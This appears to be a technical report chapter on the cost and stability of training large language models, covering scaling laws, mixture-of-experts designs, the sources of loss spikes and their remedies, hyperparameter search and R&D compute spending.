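### What a further drop in loss costs

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law, meaning that multiplying the computation by a fixed factor divides the loss by a fixed factor. The exponent is 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation, in each case when nothing else limits the model. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the computation.

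The later formula includes a minimum loss, so the power law applies only to the excess above it. If developers divide each budget optimally between size and data, the excess is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.178, and halving it takes about 49 times the computation. Going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters multiplies the computation by 100 and lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.886. Another 100-fold increase lowers it only to 1.848.

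Each further drop of the same size in loss therefore takes more computation than the last. Starting from Chinchilla, lowering the loss by 0.05 takes about 9 times the computation, and lowering it by another 0.05 multiplies the computation by about 35 again. A third drop of 0.05 would bring the loss within 0.01 of the floor, but the estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the formula can't reliably predict how much computation that drop would take.

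These are fitted curves, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating such a law as a universal theorem, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. Loss is also a poor guide to how useful a model is. The formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, only 0.026 higher than for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla's score on the exam questions was 7.6 percentage points higher.

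### The 2020 warning

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, looked at 1,058 research papers and concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable." On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the computation for one pass through the network had grown as about the ninth power of performance, which they defined in effect as one divided by the error rate. The lowest exponent that theory allowed was four. When they measured computation by the hardware used for training, the exponent was about 14. At that rate, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the computation and cost an estimated $100 billion or so, which they didn't expect anyone to pay.

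The prediction of diminishing returns was right. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for language looks even less favorable, since it makes computation grow as the twentieth power of one over the loss. But developers kept paying for more computation. According to Epoch AI, the trend in computation for the largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, and the frontier of its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Computation multiplies each year while the index gains a roughly constant number of points, which fits diminishing returns, although better methods account for some of the gain.

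Thompson and colleagues underestimated how much companies would spend on computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers serving customers and running experiments as well as training, so it isn't the price of one model. Still, one company's annual spending is approaching sums that looked absurd in 2020.

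The warning was also conditional, because Thompson and colleagues said that progress would need much more efficient methods. They estimated that three years of better algorithms had been equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. Developers found more efficient methods, and the most important design change for very large language models has probably been the mixture of experts.

### More parameters, less arithmetic

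A mixture of experts adds parameters without adding much arithmetic, because each token uses only a few of the experts. In most layers of the K2 Team's largest model, a token goes through these steps:

1. The router, a small matrix of weights, turns the token's list of numbers into one score for each of the 192 experts.
2. Only the eight experts with the highest scores and the shared expert process the token.
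3. The program multiplies the chosen experts' outputs by weights derived from their scores, adds them up, and includes the shared expert's output.

Each expert has about 33 million weights, and together the experts hold 98% of the model's parameters outside its vocabulary tables.

Without correction, routers tend to distribute tokens unevenly among experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on learns faster, earns higher scores, and so receives even more, while others learn almost nothing. The chips that hold the most-used experts also become a bottleneck for the others. Developers counter this with load balancing. They may add a penalty to the loss when the token counts are uneven, or raise the scores of underused experts until they receive their share. With perfectly even routing, each of the 192 experts would process about 1.4 million of the 34 million tokens in a batch.

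*K2-Horizon* makes an unusually close comparison between a dense model and a mixture of experts, both trained on the same 21.9 trillion tokens. The dense model has 32.2 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, and the mixture of experts has 36.2 billion, of which 4.7 billion are active. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the dense model and 6.1 × 10²³ for the mixture of experts, about one-seventh as much. The dense model kept a modestly lower training loss, and at the end of pre-training it scored 1.2 to 3.7 points higher on four standard benchmarks.

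That is a very good result, but it may not all come from the usual kind of experts. The sparse model also uses a new form of attention that picks 4 of 64 small experts for part of its calculation, and a different gate on the attention output. The two models were trained on the data in different orders and with different learning rates. The comparison supports the combination of changes at this size, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

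The sparse model saves arithmetic but not memory. Its finished weights take up 75 gigabytes and the dense model's 70, because every expert has to be available in case the router picks it. Developers also spread the experts over several chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every layer that has experts. This takes time, so the saving in training time can be smaller than the sevenfold saving in arithmetic. The K2 Team kept this traffic among the eight chips of a single server, where connections are fastest.

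Researchers disagree about whether the advantage lasts as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues cited a 2022 finding that it shrinks for very large models, but noted that the study had used a fixed number of training tokens, which may have understated the benefit. A 2024 study predicted that the advantage widens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), which checked the designs of 24 scaling studies, points out a weakness in that prediction. The recommended models have 0.12 to 0.68 tokens per parameter, but the models in the experiments had 7.57 to 488.

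The largest open models of 2026 are all mixtures of experts, some with trillions of parameters. The share of parameters that are active varies widely, with about 3% in DeepSeek's largest model and 10% in NVIDIA's. Nobody has trained a dense model of that size for comparison, so the saving in computation at that scale is an extrapolation.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less computation than GPT-4.5

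Each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used around 100 times the training computation of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. OpenAI has not published either figure. The estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's.

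The explanation is post-training, the stages after pre-training. Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then learned to train models to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI judges that tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training. At a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling post-training raises total computation by 2%, while tripling pre-training raises it by almost 200%, so a company would choose to triple post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques matched earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training.

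OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that it didn't have time, because larger models are slower to run in post-training, the methods needed many experiments and much new data, and rivals were pulling ahead. Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI publication Transformer that continuing the old pattern, with 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

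So GPT-5 is weak evidence that pre-training had stopped working. It more strongly suggests that reasoning post-training could produce the same gain with much less computation, an advantage that shrinks as post-training grows. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, the computation used for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from a hundredth of the computation used for pre-training to an equal amount in eight months. Tripling it after that would double the total computation for training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more computation than GPT-4.5, while You did not expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

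The forecast for GPT-6 is still hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page from September 2026, credits big bets on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it. Epoch AI's highest estimate of training computation for any model is still for Grok 4, from July 2025. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred training computation from benchmark scores, but this method can mislead. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, so its scores alone would wrongly suggest that it took more computation to train.

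## Why do large networks become unstable during training, and what keeps them stable?

Estimates of training computation assume that the run finishes. When a large run fails partway, engineers lose the work done since the last good checkpoint and may have to change the training recipe. Some failures follow directly from the network's design, and theory explains them well. Others appear after weeks of apparently healthy training, and researchers still disagree about their causes.

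### How a signal survives a hundred layers

If every layer enlarges a signal by a tenth, as in the earlier example, 100 layers enlarge it about 13,800-fold (1.1¹⁰⁰). If every layer shrinks it by a tenth instead, 100 layers leave only about 1/38,000 of it. The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse, so the gradient for the early layers explodes or vanishes in the same way. An exploding gradient can wreck the weights in one update, and a vanishing gradient leaves the early layers almost untrained.

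Initialisation sets each layer's gain, the ratio of its output size to its input size, close to one. Each output is a sum of d inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. If the weights have mean zero and variance s², the output is on average √(d × s²) times as large as the inputs, so engineers choose s² = 1/d. At a width of 6,144, this makes a typical weight about 0.013. For ReLU layers they choose 2/d, because ReLU turns about half of the values into zeros. Training then changes the weights, and initialisation does not keep the gain close to one.

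Normalisation repeats the correction in every layer and at every step. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides each number in a token's list by the root mean square of the list. This fixes the list's overall size but not how evenly it is spread. In a list of length d, a single dominant number can still come out as large as √d, or about 90 when d is 8,192. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* use a grouped version, which splits the list into parts and normalises each separately, lowering the limit to the square root of the part's length. *K2-Horizon* reports that this made training substantially more stable. The evidence from its own runs is less clear, since the 7-billion-parameter model used grouped normalisation and needed 43 rollbacks, while the 0.9-billion-parameter model did not use it and needed three.

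With residual connections, the top of the network receives the original signal unchanged, plus the sum of what all the layers added. During backpropagation, one copy of the gradient also reaches the bottom unchanged. If 100 layers each add an unrelated contribution as large as the original signal, the total is only about ten times as large as the original, because the size of a sum of unrelated contributions grows with the square root of their number.

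### The hyper-connections case

An ordinary residual connection carries one list of numbers per token. Hyper-connections carry several, usually four, called streams. Each layer combines the streams into one input using a set of weights (the read gate), processes it as usual, and distributes its output among the streams using another set (the write gate). A learned 4 × 4 matrix also mixes the streams:

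new streams = mixing matrix × old streams + write gate × layer's output

Hyper-connections let the network pass more information between layers without making the layers themselves bigger. In a preliminary test in *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper by Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), they lowered the loss by 0.027, and the mixing matrix alone accounted for 0.022 of that.

But the mixing matrix replaces the exact copy, so a signal that crosses many layers is now multiplied by many learned matrices. When the DeepSeek researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way, the loss surged unexpectedly at around step 12,000, and the gradient's size became erratic at the same time. They multiplied the model's mixing matrices together and took the largest row sum and column sum, ignoring signs, as the worst-case gain in the forward and backward directions. This gain peaked at nearly 3,000. No single layer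 needs a large gain to produce this, because an average gain of 1.14 per step compounds to roughly that level over 60 mixing steps.

Their fix makes every mixing matrix doubly stochastic, which means it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to one. If two streams both hold the value 1, a matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) turns both into 1.1, and a hundred such layers again produce the 13,800-fold explosion. The doubly stochastic matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) leaves both at 1, however many times the network applies it.

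Each row of a doubly stochastic matrix has nonnegative entries that sum to one, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old streams and can't be larger than the largest of them. The columns also sum to one, which limits the gradient in the same way in the backward pass. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices A and B is also doubly stochastic. Both A and B leave a vector of ones unchanged, so AB does too, which means its rows sum to one. The same argument works for the columns. These limits therefore hold at any depth.

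The program makes all the entries of a learned matrix positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn 20 times, which brings their sums close to one but not exactly to one. The worst-case gain across the whole 27-billion-parameter model reached about 1.6, still far below 3,000.

The constrained model finished with a loss 0.021 lower than a model with ordinary residual connections and scored higher on all eight benchmarks, including 51.0 compared with 43.8 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The unconstrained model also beat the ordinary one on all eight, with 48.9 on BBH, so the surge didn't ruin that run. The stronger reason for the constraint is the danger that such a surge poses in deeper or longer runs.

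Hyper-connections add little computation, but the chips must move four streams in and out of memory at every layer. Without special programming, this multiplies the memory traffic for residual connections by about 11. Xie and colleagues combined operations and recomputed some intermediate values, which cut the extra training time to 6.7%. DeepSeek then used the constrained design, with four streams, in both models of *DeepSeek-V4*.

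Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, took the design apart to see which components it needed. They trained versions of a mixture of experts with 15 billion parameters:

| Read and write gates | Mixing | Loss | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary residual) | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic | 1.659 | 55.0 |
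| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |

With fixed gates, doubly stochastic mixing gives essentially no improvement over ordinary residual connections. Learned gates without mixing do about as well as DeepSeek's full design. Mixing may help so little because repeated averaging makes the streams alike. In the two-stream example above, each layer shrinks the difference between the streams by a fifth, so about 1% is left after 20 layers.

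The simplified version drops the mixing, which restores the exact copy, and computes the gates for four successive parts of the network at once to reduce memory traffic. At a width of 6,144, it added 2.4% to training time, compared with about 7.0% for the constrained design. In models with 30 billion parameters, both designs reached a loss of 1.561.

They also stress-tested 230-billion-parameter models by training them at ten times the normal learning rate. The gradient of the constrained design spiked to about 1.9 million, while the versions without mixing stayed within bounds. The guarantee covers only the mixing matrices, not the gates or the layers, so such spikes are still possible. The test doesn't show that the constrained design fails in practice, because nobody would train a real model at that learning rate, and DeepSeek used the design to complete a run with 1.6 trillion parameters.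 But if mixing adds so little to quality, it's hard to see why anyone should use it.

### When attention scores grow

Residual connections and normalisation don't limit everything inside a layer, including the scores used in attention. Attention gives each token two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To calculate how much one token should attend to another, it takes the dot product of the first token's query and the second's key, then divides by the square root of the lists' length. The softmax function then turns these scores, or logits, into weights that sum to one. A score 10 higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight.

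If the attention scores become very large, each token attends almost entirely to one other token. Softmax then passes back almost no gradient to correct this, and a small change in the weights can suddenly switch attention to a different token. The scores can also grow quickly because they depend on two sets of trained weights. If the queries and keys both grow by 10%, the scores grow by 21%.

Query-key normalisation applies RMSNorm, or a similar method, to the queries and keys before the dot product. If each query and key has 128 numbers, no score can then exceed √128, or about 11.3, unless the model learns to rescale the normalised queries and keys.

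The Kimi Team could not easily use this in Kimi K2, because the model's attention stores a compressed record instead of the full keys. Its alternative, QK-Clip, changes the weights directly after each update:

1. For each attention head (one of the parallel copies of attention in a layer), find the largest score S in the batch.
2. If S is no larger than a limit, which was 100 in Kimi K2, leave the head alone.
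3. Otherwise, multiply the head's query weights and key weights by √(100/S) each.

If the largest score S is 400, the rule halves both the query and key weights, which brings the score down to 100. All heads in Kimi K2 share one part of the key. For that part, the rule multiplies only the query weights, by the full factor of 100/S.

The developers of Motif 3, another language model, found that QK-Clip could shrink shared keys towards zero. If several heads use the same key, any one of them can trigger a reduction that affects them all, and the reductions compound. A key that loses a tenth of its size in each of 100 updates shrinks to about 1/38,000 of its original size, unless training makes it grow back.

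Gradient clipping is a much older safeguard and works regardless of where the problem starts. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a limit, the program shrinks the whole gradient to that length and keeps its direction. The K2 Team set the limit at 1.0. In its largest run, clipping acted on about 1.5% of the steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, but the loss kept spiking. AdamW divides each gradient by an average of its recent size, which would cancel out a steady reduction, so clipping mainly helps against sudden jumps.

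### Rounding errors

Chips calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer bits, but those numbers are less exact. For numbers within a format's range, the largest rounding error, as a share of the true value, is about 0.4% in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, about 6% in the more precise of the two common 8-bit formats, and 20% in the common 4-bit format. The 4-bit format can represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so programs store a scale factor for each block of numbers. A single outlier can then turn the smaller numbers in its block into zeros. If a block contains 600 and the program scales it down to 6, every number between -25 and 25 in that block becomes zero.

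Rounding can also make small updates disappear. A weight of 0.01 in bfloat16 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so an update of 0.00002 has no effect, even if repeated a thousand times. The K2 Team therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and uses 16 bits only for the forward and backward passes. *K2-V2* (2025), the team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, describes a related problem in which the overall size of the weights stopped changing when the learning rate fell below 0.0000015. The team suspected that limited numerical precision was the cause.

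DeepSeek uses 4-bit numbers for the routed experts' weights in its V4 models. It introduced the 4-bit rounding during post-training so that the model could adjust to it. NVIDIA went further and used a 4-bit format in pre-training Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first divergence in that run came from lower precision in the gradients of the output layer, where an October 2026 study also found problems.

The output layer gives every word in the vocabulary a logit, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual loss doesn't keep their overall level down. The gradients for the different words sum to zero, so updates proportional to them would keep the average logit steady. AdamW instead divides each gradient by a different number, so its updates no longer sum to zero and the average can drift.

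The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but bfloat16 rounds large numbers too coarsely to preserve small differences between logits. If two words have logits of 0 and 0.9, the second is about 2.5 times as likely, and rounding hardly affects this. Adding 300 to both logits should leave that ratio unchanged. But bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so 300 and 300.9 both become 300, and the two words look equally likely.

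In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) showed that this can destroy a run. They trained models with 28 million parameters on about 570 tokens per parameter, at a very high learning rate. Models with an entirely 16-bit output layer failed first. Those with 32-bit master weights and 16-bit arithmetic failed later, and those with 32-bit arithmetic in that layer stayed stable for all five random seeds. The logits grew in the stable models too, so growth alone didn't cause the failure. Two runs with 404-million-parameter models looked almost identical for most of training, but then the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse and never recovered. The researchers call these late failures "time-bomb spikes".

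The most common remedy, z-loss, adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (log Z)²

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits and λ is usually 0.0001. If all the logits rise by 300, log Z rises by 300 as well, and the penalty is at least 9 if log Z was not negative before, which is enormous compared with an ordinary loss. Another method subtracts the average from the output weights after every update. Chen and colleagues propose training the output layer with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a simpler optimiser that doesn't divide each gradient by a different number. All three methods prevented the late failures and kept the rounding error small. The simpler optimiser also stayed stable at the highest learning rate they tested, where every version of AdamW failed, even after tuning and in combination with the other remedies. Computing the output layer in 32 bits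 works as well, but it is slow and takes a lot of memory because the vocabulary is so large.

This is convincing evidence about small models at high learning rates. The largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers say the findings may not fully carry over to larger models in normal conditions. They didn't test 8-bit training.

### How often large runs break down

The K2 Team counts a loss spike whenever the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. It applied this definition to every pre-training run in *K2-Horizon*, including the parts that it discarded after going back to a checkpoint:

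| Model (parameters) | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded parts | Share in the first 40% of training | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

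Most spikes are harmless. In the first phase of the largest run, half lasted four steps or fewer. *K2-V2* had already limited rollbacks to wide spikes, which sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. Its monitoring program intervened only if the loss stayed above one threshold for a whole window of consecutive steps and also exceeded a second, higher threshold. For the largest K2-Horizon model, whose loss was around 0.9, the window was 10 steps and the thresholds were 0.97 and 1.2.

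The timing of the spikes suggests that a high learning rate contributes to them. In the K2-V2 run, the learning rate fell gradually, and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. The smallest K2-Horizon model was the only one in its family whose learning rate fell during pre-training, and the only one whose spikes clustered so strongly at the beginning. The team suspects that the other models kept spiking because their learning rates stayed at their peak. After pre-training, the largest model trained for another 57,000 steps at a lower learning rate and had just 12 spikes, but the data and the length of the texts also changed, so the learning rate may not be the only reason.

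When tested as a predictor of spikes, an unusually large gradient gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps, by which time the spike may already have begun.

Rolling back doesn't always help. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. Only a return to step 196,000 got the run past this point. The trouble reappeared a little later, and the engineers restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times before going further back.

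DeepSeek's engineers had similar trouble. Rollbacks restored their V4 models temporarily, but the spikes came back. They found that spikes always went together with extremely large values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the routers seemed to make these values worse. They adopted two remedies:

- Clamping limits the numbers inside each expert. The expert multiplies two lists together, so a large value in one can magnify a large value in the other. DeepSeek kept the first list between −10 and 10 and capped the input to the second at 10, so no product can exceed 100.
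- Anticipatory routing chooses the experts for each token using slightly older weights, while the rest of the calculation uses the current ones. The router then can't react immediately to a sudden change in the network. This makes training about 20% slower, so the program turns it on only after a spike, together with a short rollback, and later turns it off again.

Both worked, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, but DeepSeek doesn't claim to understand why.

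Other very large runs had no such trouble. The American company Arcee AI trained Trinity Large (2026), a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, on 17 trillion tokens and reports no loss spikes. It used Muon, a newer optimiser, along with extra normalisation and a new way of balancing the experts. Because it made these changes together, we can't tell which of them kept the run stable, or whether the company was partly lucky.

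### Can a small model give warning?

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Mitchell Wortsman and others showed that small models can reproduce some large-scale failures if the learning rate is high enough. The scores in the attention and output layers grew out of control as they had in much larger models, and query-key normalisation and z-loss helped in the same way. The team also measured how fast the attention scores grew with model size and used this to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01 without query-key normalisation, and it did.

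This meant researchers could study instability with much less compute, and Chen and colleagues still use the same approach. It works best when researchers already know which quantity to watch. They also need to train for long enough, especially now that developers train many models on far more tokens per parameter than they used to. The time-bomb spikes would not have appeared in a short test.

Size alone was a poor predictor of both spikes and rollbacks in the K2-Horizon models. The 7-billion-parameter model had almost five times as many spikes as the 32-billion-parameter model, even though both saw the same batches in the same order. However, the two models also differed in learning rate and depth.

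Zhang and colleagues stress-tested an already large model by training it at a high learning rate. This seems a sensible compromise for a new design because it can expose problems that depend on the number of layers or experts, though it can't show what happens after training on trillions of tokens.

### Competing explanations

A batch of data can trigger a spike, but only if the model is already in a vulnerable state. Engineers have often suspected bad data and skipped the batches around a spike. When Google's engineers trained PaLM, an earlier language model, they found that the same batches caused no spike when they started from a different checkpoint. Chen and colleagues found that a few tokens with a very high loss can set off a spike, but that skipping the batch only postponed the next one. The replays of the K2 Team's largest run are also consistent with this explanation.

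That state could come from the optimiser. AdamW divides an average of recent gradients by the square root of an average of their squares, and the second average usually covers more past steps. When gradients suddenly grow, the second average lags behind and the update becomes too large. But with the averaging settings used in *K2-Horizon*, the formula limits each weight's movement per step to about 1.2 times the learning rate, apart from weight decay. With the original default settings, a weight could move more than seven times the learning rate. Ordinary updates are often much smaller than the learning rate, so the lag could still matter, but it seems a weaker explanation for these runs than for older ones.

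Rounding has the best experimental support, because changing only the precision of the output layer changed the point in training at which the models failed. But it explains slow, permanent failures better than the brief spikes that make up most of the K2 Team's record. In the small models, brief spikes mostly disappeared when the RMSNorm layers had trainable scale factors.

DeepSeek's explanation, that routing amplifies extreme values, can't account for spikes in dense models, which have no routing. The K2 Team's sparse 36-billion-parameter model had about a third as many spikes as its dense 32-billion-parameter model, so routing doesn't necessarily make training less stable.

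Instability may not have a single cause. Several different faults could produce a sudden rise in the loss, and the same remedy can work for more than one reason. To separate these causes, researchers would have to repeat a large run many times from the same checkpoint, changing one thing at a time. The K2 Team has published its checkpoints, data and training code, so others could try this, though they would need a great many chips for the largest model.

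## How much of the effort goes into finding the design and the settings?

Several remedies for instability add settings, such as the limit for gradient clipping. Engineers have to choose these before a run starts, along with the network's shape, the optimiser's settings and the mix of training text. They need far fewer experiments than there are combinations, partly because they can reuse some of the choices other developers have made.

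### Counting the choices

The record in *K2-Horizon* is detailed enough to count the choices behind its largest model. Pre-training alone involved at least 45:

| Group | What the K2 Team had to choose | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Layers, width, feed-forward width, query heads, key-value heads, head size, vocabulary size, text length, normalisation groups, whether input and output share one vocabulary table, and two settings for encoding each token's position | 12 |
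| Experts | Experts per layer, experts per token, shared experts, expert size, and layers without experts | 5 |
| Optimiser | AdamW itself, its two averaging settings, learning rate, weight decay, batch size, and clipping limit | 7 |
| Schedule | Length of each of the two phases, a warm-up for each, the starting learning rate, and whether to lower the rate afterwards | 6 |
| Data mix | Shares of seven kinds of text in each phase (six shares determine the seventh) | 12 |
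| Number formats | Formats for the master weights, for the forward and backward passes, and for adding up gradients | 3 |

The next stage, in which the team lengthened the texts to 512,000 tokens, added another 20 choices. Each of its four parts had its own text length, position setting, number of steps, learning rate and warm-up. The total depends on what counts as a single choice, and it leaves out the tokenizer, the web-page filters, the division of work among chips and all of post-training.

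### Why nobody tries every combination

If engineers consider five values for each setting, five settings have 3,125 combinations, ten have nearly 10 million, and 45 have about 3 × 10³¹. Even with only five settings, pre-training the K2 Team's largest model once for each combination would take about 13 times as much arithmetic as Epoch AI's largest estimate for any training run.

Searching for good settings can take a lot of computing even with tiny models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million parameters, each in under an hour on one chip. At an hour per run, testing all combinations of ten settings would take a thousand chips more than a year.

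If the best value of each setting didn't depend on the others, engineers could tune them one at a time. For ten settings with five possible values each, that would take 41 runs (one starting run plus four alternatives per setting), instead of the roughly 10 million needed to try every combination. The number of additional runs a real search needs depends mostly on how strongly the settings interact.

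### Weak and predictable interactions

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a search that relies on weak interaction, because trying the whole grid would have been too expensive:

1. Allow only a few values for each setting, such as powers of two for the number of passes through the data.
2. Train some models around a best guess.
3. Move to a neighbouring combination if it does better, and stop when no neighbour does.

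This search can stop too early if two settings help only when they change together. The researchers' results followed smooth trends across scales, which suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for them.

Engineers understand some interactions between settings well enough to correct for them. For example, weight decay shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. In the K2 Team's largest run, that fraction was about 0.00001, so an update's influence faded over roughly 98,000 steps, or 22% of the run. Halving the weight decay when the learning rate doubles keeps this period the same, so the team chose the period first and derived the weight decay from it.

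The team also checked whether the number of experts affects the best learning rate. It trained small six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts and found no consistent trend. The dense model and the sparsest model both did best at a rate of 0.0075. The results were noisy, and the team had also varied the batch size and the length of training, but the findings supported using the same starting rate for all the models.

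Some settings hardly affect the loss, at least in small models. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) measured how much each setting contributed to the variation in loss and found that weight decay contributed almost nothing. The paper attributes this to the small size of its models, so dropping weight decay from a search for a larger model would be risky.

The clearest evidence that settings can interact strongly comes from *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of training in two languages with limited data. It varied the learning rate, weight decay and data mix together. In models with 380 million parameters, the separate effects of the three settings explained 84% of the variation in loss. That share fell to 69% at 600 million parameters and 12% at 1.43 billion. At the largest size, interactions between pairs of settings explained another 50%, and three-way interaction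 and noise accounted for the rest.

This pattern comes from one study, in a setting where data were scarce. If it were general, tuning settings one at a time could stop working as models grow, but the percentages divide up the variation without showing how large it is. Interactions could dominate in a large model because most combinations work about equally well, or because a few extreme combinations fail badly.

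### Why the target is wide

Engineers don't need the single best combination. The number of trials they need depends on how many combinations are good enough, and Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found a simple rule for this. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly as the square of the distance from them, plus random noise. The combinations within a small margin δ of the best loss therefore form an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √δ. With γ settings that matter, its volume is proportional to

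δ^(γ/2)

and so is the chance that a random combination falls inside it. If γ is 10, halving the margin takes 32 times as many random trials, but if γ is 2, it takes only twice as many. The researchers call γ the effective number of hyperparameters. It can be well below the number of settings in the search, because some have almost no effect near the optimum and others matter only in combination.

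They tested the rule by training 1,024 models with random settings on each of three tasks. The rule fitted the best 44% of results for a small language model, 57% for fine-tuning a text classifier and 34% for an image classifier. So it describes a large part of an ordinary search for settings, though the largest language model they tested had only 33 million parameters.

The noise also limits how much tuning is worthwhile. When the researchers retrained the image classifier 128 times with the same good settings, its error rate typically varied by about 0.12 percentage points. If two combinations of settings differ by less than that, training once with each can't reliably show which is better.

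### Choices that come from earlier models

For three of its dense models, the K2 Team copied the depth, width and attention heads of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It took the general design of its experts from DeepSeek, started its search for a batch size from the one used for DeepSeek-V3, and reused its own earlier method for choosing learning rates. Such borrowing removes some choices from the search and gives others a starting point, but the inherited values may be untested in combination with the new parts of the design.

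An inherited design choice can reflect years of work by other people. The original transformer normalised the numbers after each residual connection, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on normalising them before each part of a layer instead. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs again with 1,535 small training runs, which together used about as much computation as 4.6 runs of a model with a billion parameters.

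The newer design, which normalises first, gave better results at the sizes they tested and was easier to tune than the older one. But when they fitted a separate scaling law to each design and extrapolated, the fits predicted that the older design would eventually do better. They don't trust that prediction, because small errors in the estimated minimum loss dominate such long extrapolations. They judged the newer design better mainly from results near the sizes they had trained.

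### What share goes to final training runs?

Companies rarely say how many experiments they run, but some figures on spending are public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of the final training runs for released models with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

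| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar it spent on final training runs. The comparison allows for a delay of about three months between the spending and a model's release.

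The $5 billion estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors and that journalists later reported. They list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion is only one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

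The cost of a final training run can be hard to estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days of training and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives about $1.2 billion, although neither extreme is likely.

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu started from the arithmetic in each run and used

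cost = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per chip-hour actually achieved) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that pre-training achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's maximum speed, at the same range of prices, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. For reinforcement learning, they give a range of 5 to 20% of the maximum speed in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make those runs more expensive.

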